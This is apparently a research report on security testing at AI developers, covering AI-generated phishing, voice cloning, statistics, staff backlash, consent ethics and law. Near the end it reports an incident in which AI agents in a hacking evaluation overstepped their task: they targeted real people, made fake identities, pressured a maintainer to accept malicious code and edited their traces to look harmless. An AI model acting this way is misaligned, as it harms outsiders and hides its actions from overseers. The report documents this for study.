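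*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined which details make a fake email more convincing. It asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails, which they knew were fake. The emails had up to four levels of detail. The first named the person's workplace, the second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker and a shared project. Each added level raised by 28 percent the odds that someone would say they'd click, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details, or a request through the wrong channel, made people suspicious. The survey can't show what people would do in a real inbox. Francia and colleagues chose it because a field test would have meant sending highly personal deceptions to real workplaces.

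Given these results, employers can learn less from testing staff with generic templates. When personalising an email took half an hour of skilled work, most staff would only ever see generic phishing, so a low failure rate on templates was some evidence that they could resist it. At three cents an email, an attacker can now personalise messages to 2,000 employees for $60. Templates were never a good test for the 50 people who can access the model weights, because an attacker spending half an hour on each email could write to all of them by hand in about 25 hours.

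An employer could use the same software to write its tests, but would need to check the output. Czybik and colleagues reviewed every email and removed four with inappropriate content. An employer can also make a test too realistic. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that trains a model on its employees' correspondence to write better phishing tests. This raises a privacy problem. Such a test would also imitate an attacker who had already broken into the mail system, so its failure rate would exaggerate the danger from attackers without that access.

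### Cloned voices

Experiments show that few people can reliably recognise a cloned voice by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 voices with commercial software. In one test, 304 listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. In another, 300 listeners recognised a clone as AI 61 percent of the time and a real voice as real 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

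The listeners didn't know the speakers, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the voice well. But knowing the voice doesn't reliably protect people. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people correctly recognised the cloned voice of a professor they knew only 37 percent of the time. Some of the engineers at Albert Invent also clicked, even though they knew their chief executive.

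Listening harder could also make people reject genuine calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam calls to 22 people, who correctly judged whether the voice was AI or human only 37.5 percent of the time. Most listeners took five of the eight human recordings for AI. The exact figure is unreliable because the study had so few listeners and only two human speakers.

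Whether people obey the caller matters more than whether they can identify the voice. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024), an AI system phoned 240 participants who were playing employees of a fictitious company. It got sensitive information from 77 percent of those given no warning and 33 percent of those given the most explicit one. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a survey experiment with 4,100 American adults, the overall compliance rate was 16.5 percent. The two studies used different scripts and settings, and participants in both risked nothing of their own, so these rates don't predict what an engineer would do at work.

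It is safer for an AI developer to assume that its staff can't tell a fake voice from a real one, so an exercise doesn't need to test this. It should test whether they ring back on a known number before acting on a request. The tester's voice only has to be good enough that nobody refuses the request because the voice sounds wrong.

### Scoring fifty key staff

However realistic the test, a small group's result gives only an imprecise estimate of how likely its members are to click on similar emails in future. Suppose a company tests all 50 people with access to the weights and five click. Even though the company tested everyone in the group, that result is compatible with a future click rate of anywhere from about 4 to 21 percent (a 95 percent interval).

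A drop from five clicks one year to none the next would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the company might well celebrate it. If the true click rate had stayed the same, there would be about a 6 percent chance of all five clicks falling in the same year. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group for a 90 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference.

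Proving that the group is safe would be even harder. If an attacker emailed all 50 people, a failure rate of 0.2 percent would give the attacker about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one click. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about 1,500 independent tests without a click, or 30 per person. A more realistic lure reduces the error from testing with the wrong kind of email, but it doesn't solve the problem of having so few people to test.

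### Attacks that a test should not copy

The attacks that most concern AI developers are extremely long and high-stakes. A foreign intelligence officer might befriend a researcher for a year, begin an affair with him or threaten his relatives abroad. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that their three-cent emails may not match attacks that intelligence services prepare over weeks, and recruiting someone usually takes longer than that.

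A phishing test can be nearly harmless because most of the harm in real phishing comes after the click, and the tester can copy the email without stealing anything. In seduction or blackmail, the approach itself does harm. A researcher who spends six months in love with a security contractor is harmed even if he never reveals a secret, and one who believes his sister is in danger is already suffering. The tester can't remove that harm without making the test less realistic.

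Even if a hostile state will use the same methods anyway, the test would protect the weights too little to justify distressing a few employees. After a year's work, the company would have one result about one person. If he resisted, the company would learn little about his colleagues, and if he gave in, it might have caused the betrayal itself.

A company can instead test the beginning and the end of such an attack. For the beginning, a tester could send a researcher one friendly message after a conference, suggest moving to a private messaging app, and stop there, to see whether he reports the contact. A good result doesn't show what he would do a year later, when he might be attached to the other person or have something to hide.

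To test the last stage of an insider attack, the company can assume that recruitment has succeeded and have an employee who has agreed to play the traitor try to take the decoy weights, much as Facebook used an engineer as an accomplice. The test can copy a real insider's access exactly without anyone having to seduce or threaten the employee, and it shows how much one disloyal person could steal.

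### Matching realism to the question

High realism is most useful when a single successful deception would be enough to prove a weakness. If a help-desk worker resets a password for a deepfake of an executive, the company knows it has a gap without testing a large sample. But one refusal doesn't prove that the next worker would refuse.

| What the company wants to know | How realistic the test must be |
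|---|---|
| Do staff know how to report an email? | Not at all; they can know it is a test |
| Has the failure rate changed? | Moderately, with a lure that stays equally hard |
| Can a false executive get a password reset? | Highly, in the channel and apparent identity |
| How soon would staff report a targeted attack? | Highly, in the lure and knowledge of the target |
| What could an attacker do with one stolen account? | Highly, in the account and network; nobody has to be tricked into giving up the account |
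| Would a researcher resist a year of courtship or threats? | So highly that no acceptable test exists |

A test of how fast staff report an attack needs a realistic lure. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, people who didn't intend to click on an email were less likely to say they would report it, and more likely to say they would delete it, if it was more personalised. A company that times the first report of a generic phishing email may therefore expect a warning within minutes, when the first report of a well-researched attack might come much later or not at all.

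## Backlash and the cost to trust

The two lures that fooled the most people in San Diego concerned vacation and dress codes, which staff care about. Some employers have gone further by sending fake bonus announcements or a fake disease alert, and several have had to apologise. In surveys, staff are less negative about simulated phishing than these incidents suggest. There have been few direct tests of the most serious charge, that simulated phishing destroys the trust security depends on.

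### Four tests that caused an outcry

In September 2020 Tribune Publishing, whose newspapers included the Chicago Tribune and the Baltimore Sun, sent staff a phishing test that promised bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000. According to The Daily Beast's *Tribune Publishing, Which Permanently Cut Salaries This Year, Phishes Employees*, the email credited the money to "ongoing efforts to cut our costs". The company had permanently cut the pay of all non-union staff that year, closed newsrooms and furloughed reporters. Journalists protested on Twitter, and the company apologised. In a letter published by NewsGuild (2020), the journalists' union branches called the email "utterly heartless" and the apology "far from sufficient".

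Three months later the internet domain company GoDaddy tested its staff with a fake offer of a $650 holiday bonus for filling in a form, as the Copper Courier first reported. Two days after that, about 500 people learned that they had failed the test and would have to take security training, according to Engadget's *GoDaddy phishing 'test' teased employees with a fake holiday bonus* (2020). GoDaddy apologised for being insensitive, but told AFP that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today", NDTV reports.

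In April 2021 West Midlands Trains, a British rail company, emailed staff a phishing test that thanked them for their work during the pandemic and offered them a one-off payment. Gahir (2021), in *Cynical and shocking*, says more than 400 people got the email, while The Journal (2021) reports that the transport union TSSA put the figure at 2,500. The union pointed out that one of the company's workers had died of Covid-19, and demanded an apology. The company defended the email as a close imitation of what criminals do, and Newshub (2021) thought an apology unlikely.

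On a Sunday in August 2024, UC Santa Cruz sent its staff a simulated phishing email claiming that an employee had caught Ebola on a trip to South Africa. The campus health centre denied the claim the same day, in UC Santa Cruz's *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024). Lookout Santa Cruz reports that on Monday the university's security chief apologised for causing panic, for "potentially undermining trust in public health messaging" and for spreading harmful information about South Africa. According to Hughey (2024), in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, the security team had modelled the test on a real incident and began a review of its procedures. Alicia Riley, a public-health researcher who criticised the test, had recognised the email as fake and reported it, and the congratulatory reply made her angrier. An offensive lure can therefore alienate people who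 pass the test as well as those who fail.

In all four cases the employer raised a false hope or fear about something that mattered to staff outside work, so the email could upset people whether or not they clicked. Three of the four employers apologised. None seems to have published data on how the exercise affected later clicking, reporting or resignations. Calculating a failure rate from GoDaddy's 500 failures would require knowing how many people got the email.

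The West Midlands union objected to the lure more than to the testing. Its leader said the company "could and should have used any other pretext". Duller pretexts also work. *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) describes a test of 7,044 email accounts at a German university hospital. The emails were about an Outlook upgrade or a payroll system update, and between 18 and 40 percent of recipients used the fake login page, depending on the version. Adding alarming words such as "ACHTUNG" made no significant difference. An employer can therefore make a test hard without promising staff money.

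These scandals are a biased sample. Sjouwerman (2020), in *Tribune Publishing apologizes for fake bonus offer in phishing-simulation email*, writes that KnowBe4, the vendor whose system Tribune used, sends more than 10 million simulated phishing tests a month and that they rarely go wrong. KnowBe4 has an obvious interest in saying so, but very few tests do reach the press. The scandals also undercount the harm, because staff who quietly resent a test don't make the news.

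Employers have kept making the mistake of testing staff with fake offers of benefits. In April 2022, Oregon Health & Science University apologised for a phishing test that falsely offered up to $7,500 in hardship aid (OPB, *OHSU apologizes after phishing test draws complaints*, 2022). ITPro reports that a Canadian health authority apologised in 2026 for a fake offer of paid leave.

### What staff say when asked

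Most employees who answer surveys about simulated phishing approve of it. In *Employees’ Attitudes towards Phishing Simulations*, Schiller, Adamsky and colleagues (2024) surveyed 757 people at a multinational company that had run tests for over a year, and 86.9 percent viewed the tests positively or very positively. The researchers also interviewed 22 people and found no evidence that employees felt attacked by their employer, but did find that a lack of communication and feedback could worsen attitudes. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) describes a survey at a much smaller firm, where the 21 of 93 employees who responded rated phishing tests the most effective of the methods tried.

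In the 2024 ETH Zurich study, Lain and colleagues invited about 200 participants to an interview, and 25 accepted. Twenty of them had failed at least two of the three tests, but most thought the tests were a good idea. A minority were upset. Some wanted more frequent tests, and others said compulsory training would add to an already heavy workload, which was the closest the interviews came to evidence of fatigue.

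People who volunteer for an interview may like the tests more than those who decline. The company had also been running tests for years, so its staff had got used to them. Staff at an AI developer running its first tests might react worse.

People who approve of the tests may still find them unpleasant. In *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024) gave a questionnaire to employees at a manufacturing company as soon as they had clicked on a simulated phishing email or reported it. Of the 7,554 people who did either, 408 (5.4 percent) answered.

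| Average answer | Clicked (309 people) | Reported (99 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress right now (1–10) | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day (1–10) | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Confidence in handling phishing (1–5) | 3.56 | 4.10 |

Schöps and colleagues conclude that falling for a test raises stress. The people who clicked said they felt slightly more stressed than before, but their stress was no higher than on an ordinary working day. The people who reported the email were unusually calm, which explains much of the gap between the two groups. Some reactions were nonetheless much worse than the average. One person who clicked wrote of now feeling "worthless within the company".

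The difference in confidence is harder to interpret, because less confident people may have been more likely to click. Of 21 employees interviewed, four said the campaign had made them less confident and eight said it had made them more confident. All 21 still thought the campaign was a good thing.

Feelings were stronger at the German hospital. Of the people who used the fake login page, 530 (28.8 percent) answered a short survey. Sixty percent said they were at least moderately scared, about 40 percent felt ashamed or guilty to that degree, and 25 percent felt hostile. The survey asked only about these four feelings, so nobody could record relief or amusement, and people answered it moments after learning of their mistake. The results are good evidence that people were shocked, but they don't show how long the shock lasted.

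Hospital staff work under unusual strain. According to Tolsdorf and colleagues, an Italian hospital stopped its simulated phishing campaign after complaints from staff and their union. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues, 2022) describes that campaign.

These results are compatible, because an employee can be frightened for a minute and later decide the test was worthwhile. But the results all concern phishing emails, and employees' approval probably doesn't extend to a month of lunches with a fake recruiter or to a drill like the Hawthorn Center's.

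### From lost trust to weaker security

The best-known case against simulated phishing is *Should you phish your own employees?* (Bentham's Gaze, 2017), by the security researchers Steven Murdoch and Angela Sasse. They argue that the tests barely reduce clicking, waste time by making staff puzzle over ordinary emails, and damage trust because the employer keeps impersonating colleagues to probe its staff for weakness. A Bentham's Gaze follow-up compares the practice to police committing burglaries to teach people to lock their doors. Lost trust could weaken security in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

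**Hiding mistakes (argued).** Murdoch and Sasse say that people who fear blame will be less likely to admit that they clicked on a real phishing email. This would be the most damaging effect, since a security team can't reset a stolen password it doesn't know about. A report from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that some claims about lost trust and reduced reporting "have not been directly tested". In the university records studied by Hydari and colleagues, people who clicked on one test were marginally more likely to report the next. This is slight evidence against the concern, but reporting a suspicious email is easier than admitting a mistake.

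Deceptive tests may lead staff to ignore genuine messages. The security chief at Santa Cruz conceded that the Ebola email might have made staff doubt a real health alert. An employer could check for this effect by comparing how many people act on genuine announcements before and after a test, but none of these studies did.

The ETH Zurich interviews suggest that staff who assume every suspicious email is a test may stop being careful, even without any loss of trust. One employee who had failed two tests believed he had never received a real phishing email at work. Another said he was "100% sure" that both test emails were bad and opened them anyway.

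Schöps and colleagues interviewed 21 employees, eight of whom thought staff should not discuss a test campaign while it was running because that would spoil it. Staff can't tell a test from a real attack, so the same silence could delay a real warning. Nobody has measured this effect during an attack.

**Exercises can flood the security team, but this is avoidable.** Murdoch and Sasse report that in the 2014 trial by Caputo and colleagues, panicked employees overwhelmed the help desk with calls, and many resented the security staff when they learned it was an exercise. The Swiss company with a reporting button did not have this problem because software sorted the reports first.

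**Seeing the security team as an opponent (measured, with mixed results).** A quarter of the German hospital's respondents felt hostile just after failing, but Schiller and colleagues found no sign of lasting hostility at their company. Murdoch and Sasse argue that resentment raises the risk of insider attacks, most of which begin with a disgruntled employee. Nobody has shown that a phishing test ever caused such an attack, but they are so rare that an increase would be almost impossible to detect at a single company.

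Someone can accept much of this criticism and still support the tests. Attackers "do not care about you", a guest on an ITPro podcast said, so staff will receive manipulative emails whatever their employer does. The guest also said employers should choose their scenarios considerately. Most of the harms above come from cruel lures, blame or poor communication, which employers can avoid.

Murdoch and Sasse suggest measuring vulnerability with the real phishing emails that every organisation receives. The employer then deceives no one, but it may never learn about emails that nobody reported, and it can't keep the emails' difficulty constant.

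The San Diego trial supported Murdoch and Sasse's claim that the tests do little to reduce clicking. Their claim about trust is less well supported, since every interviewee in *Simulated Stress*, which Sasse co-authored, approved of the campaign. Their case is therefore strong against frequent tests meant as training, but weaker against an occasional test that has an inoffensive lure and is used only for measurement.

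### Punishing people who fail

Many employers penalise security mistakes. In a survey summarised by CREST, which covered more than phishing, 63 percent of organisations had informed the employee's manager, 42 percent had taken disciplinary action, 32 percent had reduced the employee's access to systems, and 15 percent had named and shamed employees.

Some evidence suggests that threats reduce clicking. Among people who failed at least once in the 2024 ETH Zurich study, 6.6 percent of those sent the warning email clicked on all three tests, compared with 12.6 percent of those who saw only a training page and 15 percent of those who got neither. The groups were small (6.6 percent is nine people), but the warned group clicked significantly less than either other group. The threat of compulsory training was mild, and Lain and colleagues didn't measure whether warned employees became less willing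 to admit a real mistake.

CREST also describes a laboratory experiment that compared a brief training message, a compulsory course and a loss of payment. All three improved behaviour compared with a control group. Participants saw the course and the loss of payment as relatively unfair, and both seemed to make them more anxious. The brief message had neither drawback, so punishment wasn't needed to improve behaviour in this experiment. However, the participants' careers weren't at stake, and a real disciplinary warning could have much larger effects.

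Exercises can distress staff even when failing carries no penalty. The German hospital told people who failed that they were anonymous and would face no professional consequences, but 60 percent of those who answered its survey were still scared.

No study cited here compares how often people report their own real mistakes with and without penalties, though that matters more than the failure rate. Suppose a real phishing email fools five of the 50 people with access to the model weights. If 60 percent of those fooled report it immediately, two stolen passwords go unreported. If penalties cut the number fooled to four but only 40 percent report it, the number of unreported thefts rises to 2.4. With these invented figures, penalties do harm if fewer than 50 percent of those fooled report it.

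An AI developer would therefore do better not to punish failures until someone has measured that effect. Reducing a person's access after repeated failures is easier to defend if the company does it to limit the damage from a stolen account, but staff may still see it as punishment.

### What differs at an AI developer

No published study measures how staff at a frontier AI company react to deceptive tests, so most of what follows is inference. The closest comparison is an anecdote from Murdoch and Sasse about highly paid traders at a merchant bank, who were angry about simulated phishing and didn't click any less. One complaint was that the bank's own security specialists couldn't always tell which emails were phishing either. The chief information officer gave staff an "I'm not sure" button that forwarded doubtful emails to the security team, and clicking reportedly fell to "virtually zero".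 The anecdote includes no figures or comparison group, but AI researchers are also highly paid, confident and hard to replace.

Researchers at AI developers can also leave easily. A researcher who resigns over a humiliating test and joins a rival takes years of research knowledge with them, even if they never copy a file or break a confidentiality agreement. Backlash could therefore cause the kind of loss that the exercise was meant to prevent. One bad phishing test is unlikely to make someone quit a job they otherwise like, but it could persuade someone who already has another offer to accept it.

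Suspicion also does more harm among researchers because much of their useful mail comes from strangers, including questions about papers, invitations to speak and proposals to collaborate. If a company often imitates these messages, researchers may stop answering the real ones, and unanswered mail wouldn't show up in any security report. It would be worse to test staff with a fake warning that a model had escaped from its test environment. People might then hesitate over a real warning, as Santa Cruz staff might over a real health alert.

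Staff who already think their company's security is weak, as some at OpenAI did, might welcome a realistic test, but they might also be annoyed at being tested while weaknesses they had reported remained unfixed. At companies that already monitor employees' activity, staff could see a fake recruiter as more surveillance. Tests that imitate a journalist or a whistleblowing charity are the riskiest, because staff with a genuine safety concern might then be afraid to contact either.

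Not all security staff at the large AI developers support the tests. Matt Linton of Google argued in 2024 that simulated phishing has harmful side effects and that there is "no evidence" it leads to fewer successful attacks, according to Slashdot's *Google: Stop Trying To Trick Employees With Fake Phishing Emails*.

A company could measure its own staff's reaction fairly cheaply. It could randomly choose which teams receive a test, then send every team the same anonymous survey a month later, asking whether they would tell the security team if they clicked on something bad. With 500 people in each group, the survey would have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent in the share who say they would. It could miss a smaller fall, and people may not do what they say they would, but the result would still be better evidence than any of the public scandals provides.

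## Consent, deception and employees' rights

Surveys can show that most staff accept simulated phishing, but not that each person tested has agreed to it. Asking a researcher to consent to a particular test would ruin it, because if she knows that a fake recruiter will call on Tuesday, she will be ready for him. She could instead agree to be tested at some point, but she may worry that refusing her employer's request would make her look careless or disloyal.

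*The Menlo Report* (2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, sets out ethical guidelines for academic research on computer security. It divides informed consent into notice, comprehension and voluntariness. People have to know what they are agreeing to, understand it, and be free to refuse or withdraw without penalty. An employee's general agreement is weak on notice because she doesn't know what form the deception will take, and weak on voluntariness because her employer controls her pay and promotion.

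### Four ways to handle consent

An employer can run an exercise without telling staff in advance. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* describes a phishing experiment on 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. The employees learned of the experiment only after it ended, so they could not prepare for it or decline to take part.

A policy notice is more open. The employer tells staff that tests happen but not when, as UC San Diego Health did, and staff still can't refuse. In *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, a post for the internet research group CAIDA, kc (2009) doubted that a notice would make people unusually careful for long. People who know that someone is studying them for the next hour will probably change their behaviour, but they may not keep it up for a year. San Diego's results fit this, since more than half of employees clicked at some point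 despite knowing about the tests. The trial had no group that didn't know, so it can't show how many more would have clicked without the notice. This hardly matters to an employer whose notice is permanent, because real attackers will also face staff who have read it.

Under the third arrangement, staff agree in advance to let the employer deceive them within stated limits. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) calls this "authorized deception". Its model consent form for patients states that the investigators have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent committee has checked that the form describes the major risks accurately, and that an explanation will follow. An AI developer's version might read: "Up to three times a year, you may receive a fake message or call. It will never concern your health, family or pay. We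 will not record your voice, the result will not affect your job, and we will explain the test within two weeks."

The little evidence available suggests that warning participants about deception doesn't necessarily spoil a study. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment by Holmes and Bennett, who told psychology students to expect painful electric shocks that never came. Students told beforehand that a few experiments use deception were as anxious as the others, and their pulse and breathing rates did not differ. But a remark about "a few experiments" is a much weaker warning than the one Miller and colleagues propose.

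Letting people refuse to be tested makes the results less accurate. If 40 of the 50 people with access to the model weights agree and 8 percent of them fail, the company may believits failure rate is 8 percent. If the ten who refused would have failed 20 percent of the time, the true rate is 10.4 percent, which is the rate that matters because an attacker can email all 50. A company could avoid this problem by making agreement a condition of access to the weights. Anyone who refused would then lose a role, so the company should at least tell candidates about the condition before they accept the job.

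The last arrangement is to ask for consent afterwards. According to *The Menlo Report*, ethics boards that waive consent often require researchers to notify people later and let them have their data destroyed. Letting people withdraw also makes the measured failure rate less accurate, because those who failed have the most reason to do so. If five of the 50 click and two of those five withdraw, the rate falls from 10 percent to 6.3 percent.

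Employers can combine these arrangements. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a phishing study at a Norwegian hospital, the researchers notified administrators beforehand, debriefed participants and obtained their informed consent. For ordinary phishing tests, a clear policy notice and a chance to withdraw afterwards seem enough. A phone call from someone posing as a colleague or a meeting with someone posing as a recruiter is much more intrusive, and of the four arrangements, only advance agreement gives people a real chance to refuse.

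### Harmless deception can still be a wrong

Ethicists disagree mainly over whether deceiving someone is wrong even if it does them no harm. In *Designing and conducting phishing experiments*, Finn and Jakobsson (2007) drew on experience of running such experiments and reviewing them for an ethics board. In a passage that kc quotes, they argue that a phishing study shouldn't harm anyone's welfare if the researchers keep the data secure. They add that US research rules don't treat deception as a violation of a right, and that nobody has a recognised absolute right to the truth.

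Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, thinks that people have a right not to be deceived, which comes from their basic interest in being in touch with reality. Um accepts that the right isn't absolute, but thinks that only a weightier consideration, such as saving a life, can override it, and that the absence of harm is not enough. Um compares deception to taking someone's money, which is borrowing if they have agreed to it and stealing otherwise.

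On this view, nothing the employer does later can make up for denying employees a choice. An apology is hollow if the employer planned the deception and would do it again, as a company that tests its staff every month would. Um also argues that researchers can't justify deception by saying that most people wouldn't mind. The same objection applies to an employer that cites a survey in which 87 percent of staff approve of phishing tests, because the other 13 percent did not agree.

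Um's argument is strongest against tests that nobody knew about. An employee who has read a clear policy has had some chance to object or leave, and one who has signed an agreement has had more. Under Um's argument, an employer can also reply that the theft of a powerful AI model could hurt many people outside the company, but that justifies only tests that make theft less likely. A test that reveals that the help desk will reset a password for an impostor could do so. Embedded training that lowers the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points is much harder to justify on this ground.

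People often excuse everyday lies, such as false praise, because the lies benefit the person who hears them. Miller and colleagues also argue that this defence doesn't cover deception in research, which benefits science instead. Simulated phishing mainly benefits the company. An employer can say that it teaches the people it deceives, but most of them learn very little.

Virtue ethics is more favorable to testing because it starts from the communities people belong to rather than from individual rights. On this view, someone who shares in the life of a company, and of the society that depends on it, has some obligation to help protect both, so a moderate test can be acceptable without consent. The testers still need ethical training, have to reduce the harm they cause, and should get some degree of consent where they can. The weakness of this argument is that the employer usually decides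 what the community needs, so a company could use it to justify almost any test unless somebody independent of the security team judged what was moderate.

Deception can also affect the people who carry it out. Miller and colleagues worry that practising it weakens a person's disposition to be honest, and Um cites a research assistant who still felt guilty about helping to deceive people in an experiment. A security team that lies to its colleagues every month also risks not being believed in an emergency.

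### Whether a security duty replaces consent

Defenders of workplace tests often say that the tests need less consent than research does, because staff have agreed to protect the company's secrets and the company is entitled to check that they do. As kc notes, companies don't need an ethics board's approval for such tests.

The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) supports part of this claim. It lets psychologists study job or organisational effectiveness in a workplace without consent, but only if nobody would reasonably expect the study to cause distress or harm, it poses no risk to participants' employability, and the psychologists protect confidentiality. The code binds psychologists rather than security teams. It may also change, as a task force was still discussing a draft revision in August 2026, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

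Many workplace tests would fail those conditions. An employer that disciplines people who click on a test email, or reports them to their managers, puts their employability at risk. A fake offer of money for secrets would fail even more clearly. A dull email about a shared document might pass if the employer kept the results confidential, but the fear and shame that staff reported at the German hospital make this uncertain.

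Research participants can leave a study and lose almost nothing, while an employee who wants to avoid her company's tests may have to leave her job. Her duty to protect passwords implies that the company may check whether she does so, but not that it may befriend her under a false name. The duty therefore justifies tests that resemble the ordinary risks of the job and carry no penalty, but this justification gets weaker the further a test reaches into her private life.

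### The San Diego trial and debriefing

UC San Diego Health is an example of a fairly careful employer. It promised staff that their results would not affect their employment. Its security, legal and research compliance teams approved the work. The researchers from outside the hospital system received only anonymous records, and the university's human subjects board ruled that their study was not human-subjects research, because the data already existed and identified nobody.

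Ho and colleagues defend the study by its consequences. They argue that the hospital was already testing its staff, so analysing the results created no new work or privacy risk, and the findings could benefit the staff. This is a good defence of the analysis but a weaker one of the tests, which the hospital would have had to justify even if no researcher had seen the data.

The debriefing was the weakest part. The hospital gave none beyond the training page, which only people who clicked could see. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message. Someone in that group who clicked on the vacation notice might have kept believing that the policy had changed, or worried that the broken page meant real trouble.

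There was a good reason not to explain the deception to the control group during the trial, since an explanation would have been a form of training. That reason no longer applied after the last campaign in October 2023. Under the APA's code, psychologists must explain a deception no later than the end of data collection. The hospital could have sent all staff a list of the fake emails, though it could not then have reused them.

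Um lists four purposes of debriefing: to correct false beliefs, relieve distress, justify the deception to the people deceived, and let them withdraw their data. A training page that people close after a few seconds might correct false beliefs but is unlikely to achieve the other three.

Finn and Jakobsson suggest that debriefing people might do more harm than the test did, because someone who never learns that an email was fake can't be upset about it. kc replies that if people would be upset to learn they were deceived, that is hardly a reason to deceive them more completely. *The Menlo Report* treats phishing studies as a hard case and leaves ethics boards to weigh the distress of finding out against the value of the research.

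Finn and Jakobsson's argument is reasonable for a single experiment on strangers, but much less persuasive in a workplace, where colleagues compare emails and are likely to discover the test anyway. An employer can also limit the distress by sending everyone the same short message after a campaign, explaining which emails were fake, why the company sent them, what it recorded and when it will delete the records, without revealing who clicked.

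### People who agreed to nothing

A test can also involve people who have no duty to the company, or who never knew that their names were being used. In an early experiment by Jagatic and colleagues (2007), described in teaching slides from the University of Chicago, researchers sent college students harmless phishing messages, some of which appeared to come from a stranger and others from a friend. The campus support centre received 30 complaints, equal to 1.7 percent of participants. This small number may not reflect how the friends felt, because some of them may never have learned that the researchers had used their names.

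*The Menlo Report* asks researchers to respect people who are affected by a study without being its subjects, and warns that one person's consent doesn't cover the rest of a group. For an AI developer, this means asking a colleague before imitating her voice or using her name, or inventing a fictional colleague instead. At Albert Invent, testers cloned the voice of the chief executive, who had ordered the test himself. Employees' families should be off limits. A message that appears to come from an employee's husband deceives the employee and uses her husband, who has accepted no security duty.

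Social-Engineer, a firm that sells such tests, tells testers in its *Social Engineering Code of Ethics* not to publicise weaknesses in ways that hurt the people in and around a test, and to "leave others feeling better for having met you". Testers are unlikely to meet the second standard if a receptionist gets into trouble for letting them in.

In July 2026, AI agents in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted outsiders who were never meant to be involved. The test measured how well the agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in ten of 122 runs and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol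 took the other two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the volunteers and developers who maintained the project, created several fake identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. In the same effort, the agent sent other people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code.

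AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. The institute can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules.

The maintainers were worse off than an employee in a phishing test because they had no policy notice, no employer to complain to and no control team watching over them. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alarm, but the activity had begun three days earlier. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. *The Menlo Report* recommends that, before a study begins, researchers prepare a list of people to notify.

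Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports a related accident at Irregular, a firm that tests OpenAI's models. The models had internet access by mistake and hacked a real site with the same name as an invented company in the exercise.

An AI developer might well use agents to write phishing emails or pose as recruiters, since they are cheap and good at it. Technical controls should prevent the agents from contacting anyone outside an approved list, because instructing them to stay within the rules may not be enough. Planners should also check that the people and businesses they invent do not share names with real ones.

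### Recording, data, works councils and discipline

The law limits these tests differently in California, where several large AI developers are based, and in Europe, where many have offices. The table gives the main rules, which have exceptions.

| | California | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly recording a staged call | Section 632 of the Penal Code makes it a crime unless everyone on a confidential call consents | Varies by country; section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime | Callers may generally record their own calls, but data protection law applies to the recording |
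| Personal data from a test | The California Consumer Privacy Act makes larger companies tell staff what they collect and why | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis, and staff can ask to see their records | The UK GDPR has similar requirements |
| Staff representatives | No works councils; a union may have a right to bargain over the tests | Varies by country; German works councils have a say over software that can monitor behaviour | No general equivalent of the German rule |
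| Dismissal after a failed test | Usually lawful, unless the motive is illegal or a contract forbids it | Varies by country; most German employees can be dismissed only for a justified reason | Employees with enough service can challenge an unfair dismissal |

California's recording law is stricter than the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which lets psychologists who use deception record someone's voice first and ask during the debriefing for permission to use the recording. In California, a tester who secretly recorded a confidential call would have broken the law before the debriefing began. A recording notice in the staff handbook might not help, because an employee who agrees that the company may record work calls hasn't clearly agreed to let a supposed stranger record her. The safest course is for the tester to take notes rather than record calls.

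European data protection regulators also regard employees' consent as rarely valid, because employers have so much power over staff. Employers usually rely on their "legitimate interests" instead, which means showing that the test is necessary and that staff's interests don't outweigh their own. They must also tell staff in general terms what data they collect. The UK's data protection regulator accepts covert monitoring of workers only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. Telling staff in a policy notice that such tests may happen is therefore close to a legal requirement in Europe.

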